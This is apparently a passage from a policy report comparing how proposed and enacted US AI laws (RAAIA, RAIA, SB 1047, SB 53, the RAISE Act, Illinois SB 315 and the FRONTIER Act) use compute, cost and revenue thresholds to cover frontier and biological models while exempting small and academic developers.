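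Biological models pose a more immediate problem because they can be dangerous without being broad. Someone might misuse a system that helps scientists design useful proteins or genomes. Developers of these models know about this risk. Arc trained Evo 2 without data from viruses that infect people, animals and plants. The start-up EvolutionaryScale took similar precautions with the small, open-weight version of ESM3, its 2024 protein model.

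Both models are close to RAAIA's limit of 10^24 FLOP. EvolutionaryScale reported 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the largest version of ESM3. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which takes roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If RAAIA applies to biological models, both would be in the medium-concern tier, though ESM3 exceeds the limit by only 7 per cent. A slightly smaller successor with better training data could be more capable than ESM3 and not require registration. Since the bill gives the agency authority over "general-purpose" AI, a court might also decide that neither model was covered.

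RAIA would exempt both models on two grounds, their low training cost and their status as narrow AI. At $2 per chip-hour, training ESM3 would cost about $1.5 million and training Evo 2 about $3.1 million. A company that spent $2 billion on a successor could still claim the narrow AI exemption. An official might reply that designing organisms isn't a "limited application", but the Center's announcement contains no test for settling the disagreement.

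President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain that it was 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the 10^26 threshold for general models. Developers of models above either threshold had to report their training and safety tests to the government, but they didn't need permission to proceed. ESM3 used more than ten times the biological threshold, and Evo 2 more than 20 times.

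The order's limits were meant to be temporary, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, on his first day in office. It was no longer in force when Arc announced Evo 2 a month later. A lower limit for biological models remains in the Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese AI, which prohibits certain deals involving models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if most of the data are biological sequences. The rule applies to investors, so it doesn't restrict an American laboratory that trains such a model.

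The Center could have copied the order's approach and required registration for biological models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, or about $140,000 of compute at the usual price. This would have covered more university biologists, most of whose models are harmless, and still missed most small models. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is well above Aguirre's estimate but only about a thirtieth of that threshold. A biological model can therefore be extremely good at its task and fall far below the threshold.

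### Does training computation predict danger?

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, argues that training compute predicts danger poorly. She says the relationship between compute and capability keeps changing, so a fixed threshold will soon single out the wrong models. Developers can improve a model without a larger training run by choosing better data, connecting it to other software or letting it reason for longer. She also points out that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale.

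One of her examples is Falcon-180B, a large model from 2023 that performs worse than Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B. RAAIA would have ranked the weaker model as the higher concern, since Falcon was above its limit and Llama 3 8B was below it.

In newer figures, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and scores 147.4 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released about six months later, scores 148.2 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one eighty-sixth of the computation. Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative, but the error would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

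Much of the recent progress has come from models that reason at length before they answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this threatens any legal regime that uses the scale of pretraining to decide which models need oversight. In RAAIA, the term "final training run" may also leave out some of the later stages that teach a model to reason, and the computation used to run the finished model would not count at all.

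Shortly before Hooker's paper appeared, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler conceded part of her argument in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They recommend using training compute only as a first filter, to identify the models that officials should examine more closely. Other evidence should then determine what the models' developers have to do.

The same Epoch AI table supports their view that computation is informative for comparing models of the same age. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 within two days of each other in August 2025. It used about 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8, and perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, which scores 150. Computation is a reasonably good way to find the most capable models of a particular month, but a poor way to tell whether a model is as capable as one from two years ago.

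Lawmakers also have to set a threshold somewhere. LawAI notes that governments manage to regulate with imperfect definitions in every other field, and that thresholds help keep rules narrow and proportionate. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) likewise call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools", and they want lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who criticise compute limits at length, think a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty for developers.

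But officials can correct a first filter's mistake only when it picks out a harmless model, which they can then examine and clear. Nobody examines a dangerous model that the filter misses. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore supports a low limit with light duties just above it, which is roughly how RAAIA's medium tier works. It gives less support to RAIA, whose $1 billion limit exempts nearly every model before anyone has examined its capabilities.

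### What the tests would catch

RAAIA classifies models by their results on the monthly tests as well as by computation. A model like V4-Pro, which cost only $13 million to train, would leave the medium tier once it reached 80 per cent on one of the agency's benchmarks, and its developer would then need permits.

These tests don't have to be expensive for a small developer. AISI's short tasks allow up to 2.5 million tokens for each of 350 attempts, and its ten attacks on the simulated network allow up to 100 million each, for a total of about 1.9 billion. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2, so running all the tests once would cost less than $900. Building the tests and interpreting the results cost far more, but a government institute could do that work once on behalf of all developers.

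The tests can still miss some abilities. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Tiers* that a model's abilities can be "jagged", meaning it is excellent at one task and poor at a similar one, so a benchmark may measure the wrong task. A test also shows only the minimum a model can do. AISI acknowledges that its own results probably understate the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. If V4-Pro scored 78 per cent on a benchmark, for example, a developer with better tools might get 85 per cent from it.

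Caputo and colleagues recommend assessing a system repeatedly, from before pretraining until after deployment. RAAIA covers the early part of this period with forecast scores and monthly tests. But its response to a high score is to stop training, which doesn't help if somebody discovers a dangerous ability after training has finished. Reclassifying an open-weight model at that point would come too late for the copies people had already downloaded.

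The monthly tests also don't apply to the bottom tier, so they wouldn't cover a model like Qwen 3.5 Flash if it used less than 10^24 FLOP. The agency would have to lower the threshold or persuade a court that a model with a dangerous capability isn't low-concern. The Future of Life Institute would avoid this problem by using several thresholds, any one of which could bring a system under scrutiny.

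The Center for AI Policy mentions no tests for exempt developers in its announcement of the 2025 bill. It does describe a team of government experts who would follow trends in AI and advise federal agencies. The experts could notice that a $13 million model was good at hacking, though probably only after its release. The agency could then narrow the exemption by regulation. Small developers have reason to fear this power, because officials could use it against a university as easily as against another company like DeepSeek.

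### Mistakes in both directions

No compute threshold can separate all the dangerous models from the harmless ones. If the assumption about its training data is right, Qwen 3.5 Flash used slightly less compute than Llama 3 8B, a far weaker model, so any limit low enough to cover Qwen 3.5 Flash would also cover Llama 3 8B. Lowering RAAIA's limit to 10^23 FLOP would cover both, along with BLOOM and perhaps 300 or more other models in Epoch AI's database.

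The table compares particular cases, treating the $1 billion limit as a cap on the computing cost of a single model. "Wrongly covered" means a developer would have duties even though nobody has published evidence that its model has a dangerous capability. The last row is a hypothetical case.

| Case | Training FLOP | Limit of 10^24 FLOP (RAAIA) | Limit of $1 billion (RAIA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | About 6.5 × 10^23, assuming 36 trillion tokens | Perhaps wrongly exempt | Perhaps wrongly exempt |
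| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.4 × 10^24 | Rightly covered | Wrongly exempt |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.07 × 10^24 | Covered, unless the bill applies only to general-purpose AI | Perhaps wrongly exempt |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | Covered, unless the bill applies only to general-purpose AI | Perhaps wrongly exempt |
| Olmo 2 32B | 1.2 × 10^24 | Wrongly covered | Rightly exempt |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | Wrongly covered | Rightly exempt |
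| A $1.2 billion general-purpose model that turns out to be weak | 8.6 × 10^26 | Wrongly covered | Wrongly covered |

The mistakes at 10^24 FLOP mostly burden public research projects, while those at $1 billion mostly benefit developers of cheap and capable models. The mistakes at $1 billion do more harm. Under RAAIA, the team behind Olmo would have to register a plan and run monthly tests, which is a nuisance but wouldn't stop the project unless the model scored well on them. Under RAIA, an American company could publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as V4-Pro without telling anyone beforehand, and nobody could take them back. The $1 billion limit is therefore hard to defend as a way of finding dangerous models, but it would be easier to defend as a limit for permits alone if another rule required developers of cheaper models to register and test them.

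## How have legislatures shielded small and academic developers?

American legislators have tried to protect small developers by exempting either models that seem harmless or developers below a certain size. California started with the exemption for harmless-seeming models, in a bill that AI safety groups backed, and moved towards exemptions based on developer size as opponents complained. New York and Illinois have since adopted California's size tests, and a bill in Congress would apply similar ones nationally.

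### California's limited duty exemption

SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Fei-Fei Li criticised, applied to "covered models". The 5 June version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined these as models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computation to train. Before training one, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a detailed safety plan.

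A "limited duty exemption" released the developer from these duties if the model had no "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon or do $500 million of damage by hacking critical infrastructure. A developer could claim the exemption before training if it expected the model to be no more capable than one that was already exempt, or than one not covered by the bill that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. Otherwise, the developer had to train the model under the full rules and could claim the exemption afterwards if its tests found no hazardous capability.

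The developer made the claim by explaining its reasons in a certificate sent to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. The office didn't have to approve the certificate, but the developer signed it under penalty of perjury.

That signature worried people for several reasons. The developer needed "reasonable assurance" that the model would not come close to having a hazardous capability, even after other people modified it. A capability counted even if it appeared only when outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The developer also had to follow guidance from an office that did not yet exist. Start-up investors, including Y Combinator, claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, and Wiener replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie.

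Wiener was right about perjury, and the bill stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. But an honest developer could still be found in violation, because the bill excused a good-faith error only if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the full rules. Someone might discover the capability a year later, too late to meet the deadline, and a developer that had published the weights could switch off only its own copy.

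When Wiener introduced the bill, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress argued in *New state agency would be required to certify AI models* that the red tape would entrench the biggest companies and reward new ones for "not [outperforming] old models". The exemption did favour followers, since a developer with a weaker model could rely on someone else's work. But after the June amendments, this incentive could affect only companies able to spend more than $100 million on a model.

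Legislators later removed the exemption. This probably lost them little support, because the $100 million threshold already protected small developers and the perjury clause gave opponents an easy argument. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who broadly favoured the bill, regretted the change because he thought it would make compliance notably more expensive without improving safety. A developer could still argue in its safety plan that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but it could no longer avoid writing one by showing before training that it was behind the leaders. Greenblatt had expected many developers to use the exemption, since he doubted that the first models above 10^26 FLOP would be hazardous.

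### From capability to cost

The June amendments made the bill's scope much easier to predict. Earlier versions also covered any model that a developer could expect to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Better algorithms would therefore have brought cheaper models under the bill each year. The new definition dropped that test and covered only models that exceeded both a computation threshold and a cost threshold.

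Legislators also addressed fine-tuning, which RAAIA leaves unclear. In the June version, a fine-tuned model remained a derivative of the original unless the fine-tuning used more than 25 per cent of the original computation. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that allowed up to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, which would cost about $35 million at $2 per chip-hour. In August, legislators replaced the percentage with fixed thresholds, so that a fine-tuned model counted as a covered model in its own right only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That much computation would cost about $42 million at the same price, so the $10 million threshold would rarely have affected the outcome.

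A student or start-up that adapted a large model would have had no obligations under either version, but the original developer would have had to consider what they might do with it. The more freely the bill let others fine-tune a large model, the more reason its developer had to keep the weights private, which was Li's fear.

The August amendments also removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes his veto message. He wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, regardless of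 whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

The limits that protected small developers were thus one of the governor's reasons for rejecting the bill. AISI's later results on cheap models that are good at hacking showed that he had a point. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also exempts cheap models, so he would accept a size limit when the duties on models above it were lighter.

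### Revenue tests in California and Illinois

SB 53 sorts developers by computation and then by revenue. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish a short report on each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Those that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, and send the state summaries of risks from their internal use of models. The Committee describes fines of up to $1 million for large developers and mentions none for smaller ones.

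Legislators raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' objections. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits and a proposal to let the attorney general change which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department will recommend changes each year, and only the Legislature can make them. Small developers are therefore better protected against a sudden change than they would be under RAAIA, whose agency could lower its own thresholds.

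The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected. They wanted the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek as proof that small companies can build powerful models. They also quoted the governor's expert working group, which had advised against general thresholds based on the developer. The associations represent many large companies that would benefit if smaller competitors had the same duties, but the working group's support is a reason to take the argument seriously.

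DeepSeek is a poor example, though, because its V3 model used only about a thirtieth of SB 53's compute threshold. The law wouldn't have covered it even without the revenue test. To cover it, the associations would have had to ask for a much lower compute threshold, which would also have covered the small developers that industry groups had defended the year before.

A better example is Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four times what xAI used for Grok 4. If the company trained a model with that much compute while its revenue stayed below $500 million, SB 53 would require only the short report and incident reporting.

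Some opponents, including the Chamber of Progress, rejected the bill outright. Anthropic supported it, praising the exemptions for smaller companies and the move from SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates" to disclosure. The Committee also lists the Center for AI Policy and the University of California as supporters but warns that some groups may not have had time to update their positions.

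The University of California had a reason to like SB 53 that was unrelated to exemptions. If the Legislature funds the work, the bill provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would preferably be part of the university. SB 1047 had contained a similar proposal, which even the Chamber of Progress thought would encourage competition.

Illinois adopted California's thresholds but requires more of the companies above them. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The engrossed text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets the thresholds at 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. It requires the independent audits that California dropped, but only for large developers and starting in 2028.

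### Exemptions for research

The final amendments to New York's RAISE Act kept but narrowed its exemption for university research. The version that legislators passed in 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025) covered accredited colleges and universities wherever they were. The amended law (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) exempts academic research on AI only at accredited institutions "in New York state". It adds an exemption for Empire AI, a computing consortium of the state's universities and research institutions.

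Governor Kathy Hochul wanted amendments for other reasons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53 and that legislators won back a few stronger terms. The amendments became law on 27 March 2026, according to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026), and take effect on 1 January 2027.

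An amendment to New York's RAISE Act made its university exemption more important. The original law defined a large developer by how much it had spent on computation for frontier models, while the amended law uses California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year. A big private university takes in far more than that from tuition, grants and its endowment, so without an exemption it would have the same duties as a large AI company if it trained a frontier model. California's SB 53 has no explicit academic exemption, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, so Stanford could have those duties if it trained such a model.

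Universities currently have little need for either exemption. Princeton's 300 H100s would take about 26 years to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. The 10,000 expected at Swiss universities would take about 290 days, but New York's exemption wouldn't cover a Swiss university.

Most academics will benefit more from how these laws treat fine-tuning. New York counts the compute from both the original training and any later fine-tuning when deciding whether a model is a frontier model. But a person becomes a frontier developer only if they themselves use, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP on the model. A student who briefly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model therefore has no duties, even though the model still counts as a frontier model.

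New York and Illinois also exclude some sharing from their definitions of deployment. A developer doesn't have to publish a report before giving a frontier model to someone whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Illinois also allows this for research. These exclusions resemble thezvi's proposal for an easier research permit, but they require no application, and they help start-ups as well as universities.

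The European Union's AI Act exempts research more broadly. It does not apply to models or systems developed and used solely for scientific research or, in general, to research and testing before a model goes on the market. Developers of free open-source general-purpose models can also skip some technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose this relief if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP. Apertus would be below that threshold and Llama 3.1 405B above it. The Committee notes that regulators can also consider other evidence, such as a model's capabilities and number of users, so a model below the threshold could still lose the relief.

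### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, measures a developer's size by spending as well as revenue. The text, dated 22 July 2026, lists Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the sponsor and leaves the bill number and committee blank. Congress has not enacted the bill.

The bill's requirements also start at 10^26 FLOP. Every developer above that threshold would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, usually within 72 hours. A developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Large frontier developers would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. For very large developers, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and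 a government-licensed organisation would continually assess their safety measures.

The $1 billion figure matches the limit in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 redraft, but the FRONTIER Act defines which spending counts. It includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether or not the company records the spending as an investment. A spending test suits universities better than a revenue test, since few could spend $1 billion on AI in three years. The Act would still miss a start-up like Safe Superintelligence if it spent $3 billion but earned less than $50 million, because a developer has to meet both the spending and revenue tests.

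The bill also reverses the ratchet that Chilson criticised in RAAIA. Officials would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. This guarantees small developers that officials won't lower the thresholds, but Congress would have to act if cheaper models became dangerous.

Small size would not protect a frontier developer in an emergency. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days under a provisional order and 90 days under a renewable final order. This power would not cover a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because it used less than a tenth of the computation needed to count as a frontier model.

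The bill would also override closely related state rules, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Its definitions don't exempt universities, so a university that trained a frontier model in New York would lose its state exemption and become subject to federal reporting duties. The bill could also affect universities indirectly. UIDP, a network of universities and companies that do research together, expected an earlier federal draft to do so through purchasing and research agreements, even though that draft's duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

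| Bill or law | Models covered | Developers with the fuller duties | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, plus very large fine-tunes | All developers of covered models | No exemption |
| SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | No explicit exemption |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Academic AI research exempt at accredited institutions in New York |
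| SB 315, engrossed text | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | No exemption in the definitions |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | No exemption in the definitions |

### Exempting models or exempting developers

RAAIA exempts models that it presumes harmless. Like RAAIA, the state laws base their exemptions mostly on computation, although they are usually described as exempting small companies. Their threshold is 100 times RAAIA's limit for low-concern systems, so almost every small developer is exempt regardless of revenue.

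The size tests still give a growing company advance notice of heavier duties, which RAAIA doesn't. Under RAAIA, the imaginary laboratory had to stop training when its model scored 81 per cent on a benchmark. Under the state laws, a good test score doesn't change a developer's class. California's test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company can anticipate the change, and the FRONTIER Act would allow at least 90 days to prepare a safety framework. But a small company's model can become dangerous without any increase in the company's duties.

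RAAIA's fast track might frighten developers, as the abandoned exemption in California's SB 1047 did. Both rely on a developer's own account of its model, with criminal penalties for lying. Developers were afraid to sign the SB 1047 certificate even though it excused some honest mistakes, and RAAIA's two-page form carries a possible sentence of 10 to 25 years.

It is harder to tell how much the exemptions helped these laws pass. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, California raised the threshold for the fuller duties and replaced safety mandates with disclosure, so either change could have won over Newsom and Anthropic. Opponents of any state regulation had no reason to be satisfied with a higher threshold. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political group with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, as its first target.

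None of these laws requires a general permit. New York's comes closest, because a large developer may not build or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the office's costs. But the statement need only list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and Senate Bill 8828 gives the office no express power to refuse it because a model is unsafe. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. A start-up that outgrows New York's exemption has more documents to publish but can keep training, while one that crossed into RAAIA's high-concern tier would have to stop and wait for permission. A company could therefore reasonably accept New York's rules but reject a permit system with the same exemptions.
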